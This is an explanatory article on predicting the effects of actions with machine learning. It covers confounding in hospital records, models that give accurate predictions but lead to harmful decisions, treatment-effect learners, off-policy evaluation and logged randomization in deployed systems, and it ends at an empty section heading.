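# Training models to predict the effects of actions, with randomized data as the test

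## What is the difference between predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of an action?

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, such as how a drug changes survival, how a price changes sales, or how a law changes employment. Most machine-learning models do ordinary prediction instead, which means they estimate the outcome that usually goes with the recorded features of a case. This is enough for many purposes, such as forecasting a hospital's admissions next week, which doesn't require knowing what causes them.

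The difficulty arises when someone uses a prediction to choose an action, because the model was fitted to records of actions that people chose for reasons. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, and shops discount the goods that are not selling. A model fitted to such records does not separate the effects of the actions from the reasons for choosing them. The same problem occurs in economics, online products and the training of AI systems on human feedback, but the clearest cases are in medicine.

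### Potential outcomes and the do-notation

*Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a survey of open problems in the field, traces the standard vocabulary to Jerzy Neyman's work on randomized experiments in the 1920s. If an action A is a treatment that a doctor either gives (A = 1) or withholds (A = 0), each patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The difference between them is the effect of the treatment on that patient. Only one of the two outcomes occurs, so nobody can observe the effect directly, which the statistician Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers get around this by averaging, so the treatment effects they estimate are always for a stated group, whether the whole population or only the patients who share certain features.

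A second notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The observational prediction, P(Y | A), is the probability of the outcome among cases in which somebody took the action. The interventional prediction, P(Y | do(A)), is the probability of the outcome if someone set the action from outside for every case in the group, regardless of what the doctor would have chosen. In the language of potential outcomes, P(Y | do(A = 1)) is the average of Y(1) over everybody, treated or not. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the do-operator deletes the arrows that point into the action and leaves everything else unchanged. *Causality, mediation and time* uses Pearl's word for this, "surgery".

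Confounders cause trouble because they influence both which action somebody takes and how the case turns out. In medicine, the usual confounder is the severity of the illness. The propensity is the probability that a given case received the action it received. Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues point out in *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (2024) that researchers know the propensity in a randomized trial (50% for everyone, if a fair coin decides) but can only estimate it in records of ordinary care, where it depends on the patient.

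Random assignment makes the two predictions equal. The recorded outcome for patients who received the treatment is Y(1), so P(Y | A = 1) is the average of Y(1) among the treated. If a coin flip decided who was treated, the treated are a random sample of all patients, with the same mix of ages, severities and unmeasured traits, apart from chance differences that shrink as the trial grows. The average of Y(1) among them is then the average of Y(1) in the whole group, which is P(Y | do(A = 1)). The same reasoning applies to the untreated and Y(0). When doctors choose who is treated, this reasoning no longer holds because the treated are not a random sample.

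### An example with 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same disease, and half of them have severe cases. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among patients with severe cases, 50% recover with treatment and 30% recover without it. Among those with mild cases, 90% recover with treatment and 80% recover without it. The hospital's records then look like this.

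| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 of 400 recover (50%) | 30 of 100 recover (30%) |
| Mild | 90 of 100 recover (90%) | 320 of 400 recover (80%) |
| All patients | 290 of 500 recover (58%) | 350 of 500 recover (70%) |

The treatment raises recovery by 20 points among severe patients and by 10 points among mild ones, but someone who sees only the bottom row will conclude that it lowers recovery by 12 points. If a coin flip had assigned the treatment, each group would have been half severe and half mild. Recovery would then have been 70% among the treated (the average of 50 and 90) and 55% among the untreated (the average of 30 and 80), so the treatment effect over all 1,000 patients is an increase of 15 points.

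The records differ from the true average effect by 27 points because the doctors treated mostly severe patients. Without treatment, only 40% of the treated patients would have recovered. Treatment raised this to 58%, a gain of 18 points. (The gain exceeds the average of 15 because severe patients benefit more and make up most of this group.) The untreated patients recovered at 70%, so the two groups would have differed by 30 points even if no one had been treated. Subtracting that difference from the 18-point gain gives the 12-point deficit in the records.

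Collecting more records does not help. With 500 patients in each column, the standard error of the 12-point gap is about 3 points. With 500,000 in each, it would be about a tenth of a point, but the hospital would still be estimating the wrong quantity. Testing the model on held-out records, which were not used in training, does not reveal the problem either, because the same doctors produced those records. A model that sees only the treatment and predicts 58% and 70% has a mean squared error of about 0.227 on them. A model that predicts the interventional figures, 70% and 55%, has a higher error, about 0.245. A developer who selects for held-out accuracy will therefore discard the second model, even though its predictions are the right ones for choosing a treatment.

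The same pattern appears in a real model, PREDICT, which estimates cardiovascular risk and was built on the primary-care data of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) applies the model to a woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication. Her predicted five-year risk is 11%, but it falls to 8% if the medication entry is changed to "no". This lower prediction is not a reason to advise her to stop taking the medication. The likely explanation is that earlier episodes of hypertension, which the model leaves out, led doctors to prescribe the drug and also raised the risk.

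Fitting the model only to untreated patients doesn't solve the problem, although it is common practice. In the example, 70% of untreated patients recover, but only 55% of all patients would recover if nobody were treated. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 prognostic studies of ECMO, a heart-lung machine for critically ill patients. All 58 used only patients who had been on the machine, and the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide who should go on it.

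### When adjustment for recorded confounders suffices

If the hospital in the example recorded severity, an analyst could recover the right answer without a trial. Write X for severity. The analyst computes the recovery rate within each level of X and then averages the rates using each level's share of the whole population:

P(Y | do(A)) = Σ P(Y | A, X = x) · P(X = x), summed over the values x.

For the treated, this gives half of 50% plus half of 90%, or 70%. The raw figure of 58% wrongly weights the same two rates by 80% and 20%, the shares of severe and mild patients among those the doctors chose to treat. A model that takes both severity and treatment as inputs implicitly makes the same correction.

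The calculation is valid under two conditions. The first, overlap, is that both actions occur in every kind of case. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, the records would not contain the 30% figure. A flexible model would still return a number, but it would be extrapolated from mild patients. An analyst can at least check for this problem by looking for kinds of patient that always or almost always receive the same treatment.

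The other condition is that no hidden confounder remains, meaning that among patients with the same recorded features, the choice of treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. Statisticians call this unconfoundedness, and it cannot be tested from the records. Suppose the hospital did not record severity, so we have only the bottom row of the table. Suppose also that at a second hospital all patients are alike, doctors treat half of them at random, and the treatment lowers recovery from 70% to 58%. The second hospital's records would be identical to the first's. No statistical test can tell the two hospitals apart, because they differ only in outcomes that never happened, such as how the treated patients would have fared without treatment. The bottom row alone is compatible with any average effect from minus 56 to plus 44 percentage points.

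An assumption about how doctors choose has to come from outside the data. Analysts can relax it with sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much the conclusion would change under a hidden confounder of a given strength. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) develops a version that also works when overlap fails. The result is a range rather than a single number, and analysts must still judge how strong a confounder to allow for. Feuerriegel and colleagues warn that an unmeasured confounder can give the estimated effect the wrong sign, as happened in the bottom row, and that without suitable assumptions the estimate stays biased even with infinite data. Only comparison with randomized results can show how often adjusted estimates come close in practice.

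Adjusting for every recorded feature can give a wrong estimate of an action's effect, because some features are consequences of the action. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model of covid-19 deaths, built on the records of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom, in which current smokers appeared to be at lower risk than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so part of the harm of smoking was attributed to that disease instead. The researchers who built the model warned against interpreting it causally, but policy-makers at first did so, and France nearly left smokers out of its shielding measures. Developers normally choose inputs that improve predictive accuracy, which gives them no reason to leave out consequences of the action.

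### Accurate models and harmful decisions

The best-known case is a large project in the United States in the mid-1990s, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project tested whether machine learning could predict pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that high-risk patients could be kept in hospital and low-risk patients sent home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) But a simpler system, which produced readable rules, had found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die from pneumonia.

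Patients with asthma who came in with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The low score therefore correctly predicted their risk under the hospitals' existing practice. But the project needed to predict what would happen if a hospital acted on the score and sent an asthma patient home, without the treatment that had made the score low. Records of patients in intensive care do not contain that outcome.

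The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. It could have fixed the asthma problem, but it worried that nobody could inspect the networks for other errors of the same kind. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but someone could see the weight and change its sign. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate but still readable model on 14,199 of the pneumonia patients, the asthma effect came back, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to be protective. They suspected the same cause, and their remedy was to have an expert delete or redraw the suspicious part of the model. That is sensible, but an expert would miss a confounded effect that agrees with medical expectations, and redrawing a curve by hand does not measure the true risk.

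Leaving treatment out of a model, as the pneumonia project did, remains common. Doctors in the United Kingdom use QRISK3 when deciding whether to prescribe statins. It estimates ten-year cardiovascular risk from a population in which some people started statins during follow-up. As van Geloven and colleagues note, a person may score low because similar people later received statins.

Somebody noticed the asthma rule before it harmed any patient. Hospitals that deploy a model often monitor its accuracy afterwards, but *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that this safeguard can fail completely. In its hypothetical example, a cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of the side effects, so it reserves the treatment for the patients with the longest predicted survival. The model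 correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it. The patients who would have benefited now die sooner, as the model predicted, and its measured accuracy is at least as good as before.

Suppose the hospital initially treats all 1,000 patients, and 50% of the severe and 90% of the mild recover, 700 people in total. The treatment then becomes scarce, so the hospital reserves it for patients with a good prognosis, the mild ones. Recovery among the severe drops to 30% and 100 fewer people recover, but the model's AUC rises from 0.74 to 0.81 because the two groups' recovery rates are now further apart. If a hospital instead treated nobody at first and then used the model to start treating the severe patients, recoveries would rise from 550 to 650 and the AUC would fall from 0.75 to 0.66.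 A manager who judged the model by its AUC would keep it in the first case, even though fewer patients recovered, and withdraw it in the second.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is general within a simple setting: one yes-or-no feature, a yes-or-no treatment, and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment never hurts and goes to those with the better forecast, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. If everyone received the treatment before, and it does help those who now lose it, the new policy harms them. The model's accuracy on historical data plays no part in the proof, so excellent validation results offer no protection.

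The paper also has a result about calibration, which means that, for example, half of the patients given a 50% forecast recover. If a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, it has not changed outcomes, because doctors either decide as they did before or decide differently only where the treatment has no effect. In the scarcity example, the model loses calibration after deployment, forecasting 50% for severe patients when 30% recover. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't establish whether the model helped or harmed patients, because other things in a hospital change over the same months and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from the model's. The paper's preferred test is a trial that randomly selects which caregivers get access to the model and compares how their patients fare.

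This work uses proofs and simulations, not patient data. It shows that a model can harm patients and still have good accuracy. In some of the simulations, restricted to treatments that help on average, the AUC of a harmful model rose by more than 0.1. The work does not show how often this happens in hospitals, but there is some evidence that the mechanism operates in practice. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that alter what they predict, refers to medical studies in which such predictions affected survival through resuscitation decisions. Doctors already use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a reason why the error may persist. If a hospital stops offering ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, it also stops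 collecting the data that would show whether better machines have since improved their chances.

### Medical AI and treatment outcomes

The models in these cases at least learned from what happened to patients, which most current medical AI does not. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that the field has replaced treatment outcomes with opinions and texts in both training and evaluation. They surveyed the training data of general-purpose medical models released since 2023. The large language models learn from publications, guidelines, exam questions and, in some cases, clinical notes. Only a group of smaller models, which train on sequences of events in health records and do not handle language, learn from treatments paired with what later happened to the patient.

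They found 789 evaluations that nominally concerned treatment among the 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models in a systematic review. Of those 789, 702 took guidelines or human opinion as the correct answer. Only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable treatment benchmarks based on real outcomes.

Agreement with experts is a weak substitute for randomized data, as Kaul and Khurshid show using HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which an older model, GPT-4.1, grades answers by criteria that clinicians wrote. In 5,105 judgements of factual accuracy, each made by GPT-4.1 and two clinicians, GPT-4.1 agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another. But the labels fit equally well whether GPT-4.1 is right every time or 66% of the time, because the data include no measure of the truth independent of opinion. Clinicians also never see what would have happened under the treatment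 they did not give, which limits how much they can learn about effects from experience.

The diagnosis is convincing, but the proposed remedy of training on "real treatment outcomes" needs care. The phrase refers to the outcomes of real patients together with the treatment they received, and most such data are hospital records and insurance claims. A model trained on these records learns P(Y | A). For example, a model trained on the 1,000 patients without their severity would learn 58% and 70%. Medical publications include the results of randomized trials, so a model trained on text has some indirect access to P(Y | do(A)), though mostly as averages over trial populations. The literature therefore gives less detail about individuals than the records do, but at its best it is free of confounding.

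*Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) reviews models that simulate how a patient would develop under different treatments. It raises the same objection to learning from records, where treatment reflects severity, patient preference and the institution's habits. It also reports that building the known direction of drug effects into models of intensive care improved their accuracy on unfamiliar data, and that reversing those directions reduced it. This finding suggests how the two sources might be combined.

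Kaul and Khurshid's proposal partly addresses this problem. They would train models mainly on patient records but, where possible, test them by having them predict the results of completed randomized experiments. A model that had only learned doctors' habits should do badly on this test. They concede that trials also have flaws, including dropout, low statistical power and artificial entry criteria, but argue that a model can take a trial's design as an input and so separate the bias from the effect. Van Geloven and colleagues consider randomized trials the only data from which purely predictive methods can predict the effects of interventions, but add that most trials are small and admit a narrow range of patients. This is a serious limitation when using trials to train a large model, but less so when using them to test one.

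## How is a model trained on randomized data?

Standard machine-learning methods can learn the effects of actions from randomized data, but they need a suitable training target. Each record holds the features X of a case, the action A and the outcome Y, but never both potential outcomes, so a developer cannot fit a model to the effects directly. The usual target is the average effect among cases with the same features,

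τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

which is 20 points for the severe patients in the hospital example and 10 points for the mild ones. Most of the methods also use the propensity for treatment among cases with features x, written e(x), which researchers know in a trial.

### Predicting the outcome under each action

The simplest method fits one outcome model to the treated cases and another to the untreated cases, then subtracts their predictions:

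τ̂(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x).

*Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) calls this method the T-learner, with T for "two", because it fits one model to the treated group and another to the control group, then subtracts their predictions. Random assignment lets each model estimate the outcome of an intervention, so the difference estimates the treatment's effect. But each model is trained to predict outcomes rather than that difference, and their errors may not cancel.

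Regularization often causes such errors. It penalizes complexity during training so that a model does not fit noise, typically by shrinking coefficients towards zero, and it shrinks them more when there are fewer cases. Suppose a health score falls by 10 points for each unit of severity, and the treatment does nothing for anyone. Ridge regression, a standard linear method, multiplies the coefficient of a standardized feature by about n/(n + λ), where n is the number of cases and λ is the size of the penalty. With λ = 100, the estimated fall per unit of severity shrinks from 10 points to 9.9 among 10,000 untreated cases and to 5 among 100 treated ones. Subtracting the untreated prediction from the treated one then makes the useless treatment's effect seem to rise by 4.9 points with each extra unit of severity. Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*,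 warn of the same problem with the lasso, a method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

The alternative is to fit a single model to all the data with the action as one of its inputs, and then to predict twice for each case, with the action switched on and off:

τ̂(x) = μ̂(x, 1) − μ̂(x, 0).

This is called the S-learner, with S for "single". A linear S-learner predicts the same effect for everyone unless the developer adds interaction terms between the treatment and the features, as *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025) notes.

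Here regularization tends to shrink the effects towards zero, because the action is usually a weak predictor compared with the other features. If a coin flip had assigned the treatment to the 1,000 patients, a model using severity and treatment would have a mean squared error of 0.1775, and a model that ignored the treatment would have one of 0.1838, only 3.5% higher. A penalty on complexity can easily outweigh such a small gain, and the model then predicts an effect of zero for everyone.

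Künzel and colleagues found this shrinkage in data from a Miami trial in which canvassers held ten-minute conversations at people's doors to reduce prejudice against transgender people. Among the 501 people in the final sample, the conversations raised a tolerance score by 0.22 on average, with a standard error of 0.072. A single random forest (an average of many decision trees) predicted a much smaller average effect, and almost none of its individual estimates differed significantly from zero. Attitudes measured beforehand predicted the outcome so well that the trees mostly split on those attitudes and rarely on the treatment. In a trial of 229,461 voters with only seven main features, the single forest and the pair of forests gave almost identical effects, with a correlation of 0.99. The shrinkage is therefore mainly a danger in small trials with many informative features, and it can help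 when the true effect is close to zero.

When very few cases received the action, Künzel and colleagues recommend the X-learner. It first fits separate outcome models for treated and untreated cases, then uses them to estimate a rough effect for each case. For a treated case, this is the actual outcome minus the predicted untreated outcome. For an untreated case, it is the predicted treated outcome minus the actual one. Two further models predict these rough effects from the features, with τ̂₁ trained on the treated cases and τ̂₀ on the untreated cases. The final estimate is a weighted average of the two, usually e(x)·τ̂₀(x) + (1 − e(x))·τ̂₁(x), where e(x) is the probability that a case with features x is treated. If treatment is rare, nearly all the weight goes to τ̂₁, which combines the few treated outcomes with a baseline learned from the many untreated cases. In a simulation with 1% of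 cases treated and a simple effect, the X-learner did much better than the S- and T-learners.

### Fitting the effect itself

Another approach is to construct a quantity whose average equals the effect, and to train an ordinary model to predict it. The transformed outcome is

Y* = Y · (A − e(X)) / (e(X) · (1 − e(X))).

For a treated case, Y* equals Y/e(X), and for an untreated case it equals −Y/(1 − e(X)). Among cases with features x, a share e(x) are treated and a share 1 − e(x) are untreated. Dividing by these shares cancels them, so the average of Y* is μ₁(x) − μ₀(x), which is τ(x). If a fair coin decides who is treated, each treated patient who recovers counts as +2, each untreated patient who recovers counts as −2, and everyone else counts as 0. Among severe patients, 50% recover with treatment and 30% recover without it, so the average is (½ × 50% × 2) − (½ × 30% × 2), or 20 percentage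 points.

The method is easy to apply but noisy. Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, note that it doesn't account for how many cases in a group actually received the treatment. If 520 of the 1,000 coin flips come up heads, the extra treated patients who recover look like a benefit of the treatment. The average of Y* over 1,000 patients has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with about 3 for the difference between the two groups' recovery rates. The transformed outcome performed poorly in the simulations by Künzel and colleagues.

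Nie and Wager's R-learner removes most of this noise. Let m(x) be the average outcome among cases with features x, treated and untreated together, so that m(x) = μ₀(x) + e(x)·τ(x). Rearranging gives

Y − m(X) = (A − e(X)) · τ(X) + noise.

The R-learner first fits m̂, an ordinary model that predicts the outcome without seeing the action. (If the data are not from a trial, it also has to fit ê.) The prediction for each case must come from a model that did not train on that case, since otherwise the model could absorb some of the effect. The second step looks for the function τ that minimizes

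Σ [ (Y − m̂(X)) − (A − e(X)) · τ(X) ]² + a penalty on the complexity of τ.

When a fair coin decides who is treated, m is 40% for severely ill patients. Treated patients recover 10 points more often than this, and their A − e is +0.5. Untreated patients recover 10 points less often, and their A − e is −0.5. An effect of 20 points fits both groups, because multiplying it by A − e gives +10 and −10.

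This loss has two advantages. First, the penalty applies to the effect, not the outcome, so the model can learn a simple effect even when the outcome depends on the features in complicated ways. Second, if e is known, a poor m̂ adds noise but no bias, because the coin flip is unrelated to the errors in m̂. With an accurate m̂, the standard error of the average effect in the example drops to about 2.7 points.

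The developer must use the actual treatment probabilities, even in a randomized study. Nie and Wager describe an experiment in which 59,264 of almost 1.9 million people were assigned to receive a phone call encouraging them to vote. The probability of a call varied from person to person. Ignoring this variation gave an estimated effect on turnout of 4 percentage points, while accounting for it showed with high confidence that the effect was below 1 point in either direction.

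Causal forests apply the same idea with decision trees. An ordinary tree divides the cases into groups, called leaves, with similar outcomes. A causal tree looks instead for leaves that differ in their treatment effects, and estimates each effect by comparing the treated and untreated cases in the leaf. The search favours divisions where chance has exaggerated the difference, so Athey and Imbens use one half of the data to choose the leaves and the other half to estimate the effects, a procedure they call honest estimation. A forest grows many such trees on random subsamples. In the version that Athey and Wager (2019), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, describe, a training case i gets a weight αᵢ(x) according to how often it shares a leaf with the new case x, and the estimate is

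τ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(x)(Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ))(Aᵢ − e(Xᵢ)) / Σ αᵢ(x)(Aᵢ − e(Xᵢ))².

This is the R-learner's estimate of a constant effect, fitted to the cases that resemble x. *What Makes Forest-Based Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators Work?* (2022) advises using the true randomization probability for e when the data come from a trial. It is less clear whether honesty is worth the loss of data. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015) requires honesty for its theoretical results, but *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) cites trial-like simulations in which forests performed better without it.

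A forest's estimates will vary whether or not the true effects do. Athey and Wager analysed simulated data on 10,391 pupils in 76 schools, based on a real trial of a lesson about whether intelligence can grow. The lesson had a clear positive effect on average, and the forest's estimates differed between pupils, but neither of two tests found significant evidence that the true effects differed. Künzel and colleagues reported that no method was best in every simulation. Feuerriegel and colleagues note that flexible methods generally need large samples, and that a plain linear regression is often preferable in a small trial. Choosing between trained models is also difficult because the true effect in any one case can't be observed.

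### Learning a decision rule from logged choices

Often the developer doesn't need the size of each effect, only a good rule for choosing actions. A rule π gives the probability π(a | x) of taking action a in a case with features x, and its value is the average outcome if it made every decision. The available data usually come from a different rule, the logging policy, which chose action a with probability p(a | x). The inverse-propensity estimate corrects for the difference:

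V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ · π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / p(Aᵢ | Xᵢ).

Each outcome's weight is the probability that the new rule would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the original decision-maker would take it. Suppose that the hospital in the example recorded severity, and that within each level of severity the doctors' choices were as good as random, with an 80% chance of treatment for severe patients and 20% for mild ones. For the rule "treat everyone", each treated severe patient counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 severe patients and each treated mild patient as 1/0.2 = 5 mild ones. Among the treated, 200 severe and 90 mild patients recovered, so the estimate is (200/0.8 + 90/0.2)/1,000 = 70%, the true recovery rate if everyone were treated. The same records give estimates of (30/0.2 + 320/0.8)/1,000 = 55% for "treat nobody" and (200/0.8 + 320/0.8)/1,000 = 65% for "treat only severe patients".

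The doubly robust estimate adds an outcome model q̂(x, a), which predicts the outcome of action a. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, brought it from survey statistics to the evaluation of decision rules. For a rule that always picks one action π(x), it is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [ q̂(Xᵢ, π(Xᵢ)) + (Yᵢ − q̂(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)) · 1{Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} / p̂(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) ],

where the indicator 1{…} is 1 if the recorded action is the one the rule would pick, and 0 otherwise. The first term is the model's prediction, and the second uses the weighted outcomes to correct it.

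Suppose the outcome model wrongly leaves out severity and predicts a 58% chance of recovery for every treated patient. Among the 400 treated severe patients, 200 recover, 32 fewer than predicted. Among the 100 treated mild patients, 90 recover, 32 more than predicted. With the right propensities, the correction is (−32/0.8 + 32/0.2)/1,000 = 12 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 58% to 70%. Now suppose the outcome model is right but the analyst wrongly sets every propensity to 50%. The model's predictions average 70%, and its errors sum to zero within each level of severity, so the correction is zero even with the wrong weights, and the estimate stays at 70%.

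| | Outcome model alone | Inverse propensity | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Outcome model wrong | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| Propensities wrong | 70% | 58% | 70% |
| Both parts wrong | 58% | 58% | 58% |

Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias is the average of Δ·δ, where Δ is the error in the predicted outcome and δ = 1 − p/p̂ is the relative error in the propensity. The bias is zero if either error is zero everywhere. If the prediction is 10 points too high and δ is 0.1, the bias is 1 point. When both the predicted outcome and the propensity are wrong in the example, Δ is +8 points for severe patients and −32 for mild ones, and δ is −0.6 and +0.6 respectively, so the bias is −12 points.

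If severity is a hidden confounder, an analyst who cannot see it will get both the propensities and the outcome model wrong, which is the case in the bottom row of the table. Double robustness therefore cannot replace randomization. If a system randomized its choices and logged the probabilities, the propensities are correct by construction, and the outcome model only reduces noise.

Dudík and colleagues compared the doubly robust estimate with inverse-propensity weighting on nine labelled datasets. They hid the labels and revealed only whether one randomly chosen guess was right for each example. Classifiers trained on this partial feedback had lower error with the doubly robust estimate on every dataset. On one set of handwritten digits, the error fell from 64% to 9% with the same learning algorithm. The gain was smaller when they only estimated the average number of visits per user to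 a web portal, where the typical error fell by about 14%.

Searching for the rule with the highest estimated value creates a further problem. If the logging policy took an action with probability 0.001 and the outcome happened to be good, that case counts as a thousand, and the search will favour any rule that repeats the action there. Counterfactual risk minimization, which Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, trace to work by Swaminathan and Joachims in 2015, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. In terms of value, it maximizes

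V̂(π) − λ · √(variance of the weighted outcomes / n).

A rule then scores well only if the logs contain enough evidence for it. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) had already proposed a similar method, which discards cases whose weights exceed a limit, works out how much value those cases could have contributed, and chooses the rule with the best lower bound on its value.

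The weights can also inflate the estimate for a very flexible rule. Suppose a fair coin chose the treatment and 62.5% of patients recovered. A rule that memorizes the log and repeats every recorded action gets a weight of 2 for each patient, so its estimated recovery rate is 125%. Swaminathan and Joachims use self-normalization, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients and brings the estimate back to 62.5%. Bottou and colleagues object that this can mislead when the logs barely cover some situations, because the estimate then describes only the situations that the logs do cover.

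### The cost of too little randomization

The precision of all these estimates depends on how often the logging policy took the action of interest. Suppose a system gives an action to a random 1% of 10,000 cases, and 70% of cases succeed under it. The estimate then uses only about 100 cases, and its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 points. If half the cases had received the action, the standard error would be about 0.65 points. At 1%, the plain inverse-propensity formula has a standard error of about 8.3 points, because it divides by the expected 100 cases when the actual number might be 90 or 110. Self-normalization reduces this to 4.6 points, and a doubly robust estimate that uses severity, as in the hospital example, reduces it to about 4.1.

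Better formulas cannot reduce the standard error much further, because the remaining noise is in the 100 outcomes themselves. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 2,100 treated cases, or 210,000 decisions at this rate of randomization. Learning how the effect varies requires still more cases. If the developer splits the 100 cases into ten equal groups, the standard error in each is more than 14 points.

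Randomization can also leave the people affected worse off. If the action's success rate is 15 percentage points lower than that of the usual choice, giving it to 100 people means about 15 fewer successes. That loss is trivial for a news website but could be unacceptable in a hospital.

### Randomizing a share of a deployed system's choices

A system that already makes many decisions can collect randomized data as it runs. The developer lists the acceptable actions for each case. Most of the time the system takes its preferred action, but with a small probability ε it picks at random from the list. With ε = 5% and five acceptable actions, the preferred action has a probability of 96% and each of the others 1%. The system must record the features it used, the action it took and the probability of that action, and later add the outcome. It should record the probability at the moment of the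 decision, because engineers may not be able to reconstruct it after the model has changed.

Many systems already choose with some randomness but don't record the probabilities. Athey and colleagues report that technology firms don't routinely log them, because calculating them for a large catalogue takes too much computation and many algorithms draw an item without ever calculating its probability. They propose recording one item that the system could have shown but did not, along with the ratio of the two items' probabilities, which takes less computation. The same approach could also work for chatbot responses.

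Bottou and colleagues ran an early large experiment of this kind on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. An advertisement appeared above the search results only if its score exceeded a threshold called a reserve. For each page, the system multiplied the reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and lay between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. The team collected records of 22 million pages over five weeks, then reweighted them to estimate how many advertisements and clicks, and how much revenue, the system would have produced with higher or lower reserves.

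They then checked the method's predictions against a separate, equally large group of pages on which the reserves really were about 18% lower, and the measurements closely matched. Pages with random multipliers showed slightly more advertisements than pages without randomization, but there was no significant difference in clicks or revenue.

An A/B test could also have measured the effect of an 18% cut, but only that effect, and Bottou and colleagues say such tests typically took a couple of months. Researchers can use the randomized log to estimate the effects of many changes, including ones nobody had thought of when the data were collected, such as setting different reserves for different search terms. But the estimates became much more uncertain for reserves outside the range that the random multipliers had explored. They also depended on users and advertisers not reacting to the change,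 though advertisers facing new reserves might well change their bids.

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) tested algorithms for choosing news stories for Yahoo's front page. It used a log of more than 33 million events, in which part of the traffic had received randomly chosen articles. To test a new algorithm, the researchers replayed the random traffic. Whenever the algorithm picked the article that the visitor had actually seen, they counted the event and any click, and otherwise they discarded it. Discarding events does not bias the result, because the original choice was random, but with twenty articles only about one event in twenty would be kept. Their algorithm, which used each visitor's features, got 12.5% more clicks than a standard one that did not.

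### Adaptive exploration

Li and colleagues tested a bandit, an algorithm that learns while it operates and shifts its choices towards the actions that seem to work. The simplest bandit, ε-greedy, picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the best average so far. Upper-confidence-bound methods add a bonus for uncertainty to each action's estimated value and take the action with the highest total, so they try a little-known action often at first and drop it once the data show that it is worse.

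The case for bandits is that they give the worse action to fewer cases. Suppose one action succeeds in 70% of cases and another in 55%. A fixed experiment that splits 10,000 cases evenly loses about 750 successes compared with always taking the better action. A bandit that splits only the first 1,000 cases evenly, then gives the worse action to 5% of the rest, loses about 143. This difference matters most when mistakes are serious or the options change quickly. A fixed experiment on a news story, for example, might finish after people have stopped reading it.

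But adaptive data are harder to analyse, because the choice of what to try next depends on earlier results. For example, a bandit algorithm might try an action that succeeds half the time, and try it once more only if the first attempt succeeds. The recorded success rate is 0 half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, so it averages 37.5% instead of 50%. The average is too low because the algorithm stops collecting data after an early failure, but collects more after an early success, which tends to bring an overestimate back down. A model trained on such averages will undervalue the actions that the algorithm abandoned early.

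Weighting by the logged probabilities removes this bias if every action always has some chance of being selected. Upper-confidence-bound methods usually don't meet this condition, because they pick a single action with certainty. Even when the probabilities stay positive, they can become so small that a few cases dominate the estimate and the usual confidence intervals are no longer valid. Athey and colleagues cite several methods from 2021 onwards that reweight the data again to restore valid intervals, but these methods cannot replace data that the bandit never collected.

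If the only aim is to make good decisions now, a bandit is usually better. If the logs will also be used to train later models or evaluate rules nobody has proposed yet, the system should keep a minimum probability for every acceptable action, or choose uniformly at random for a small share of traffic and use a bandit for the rest. This gives up some of the bandit's benefit, but data from the random share remain usable whatever the bandit learns.

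## How can predicted effects be checked when no one sees both outcomes?

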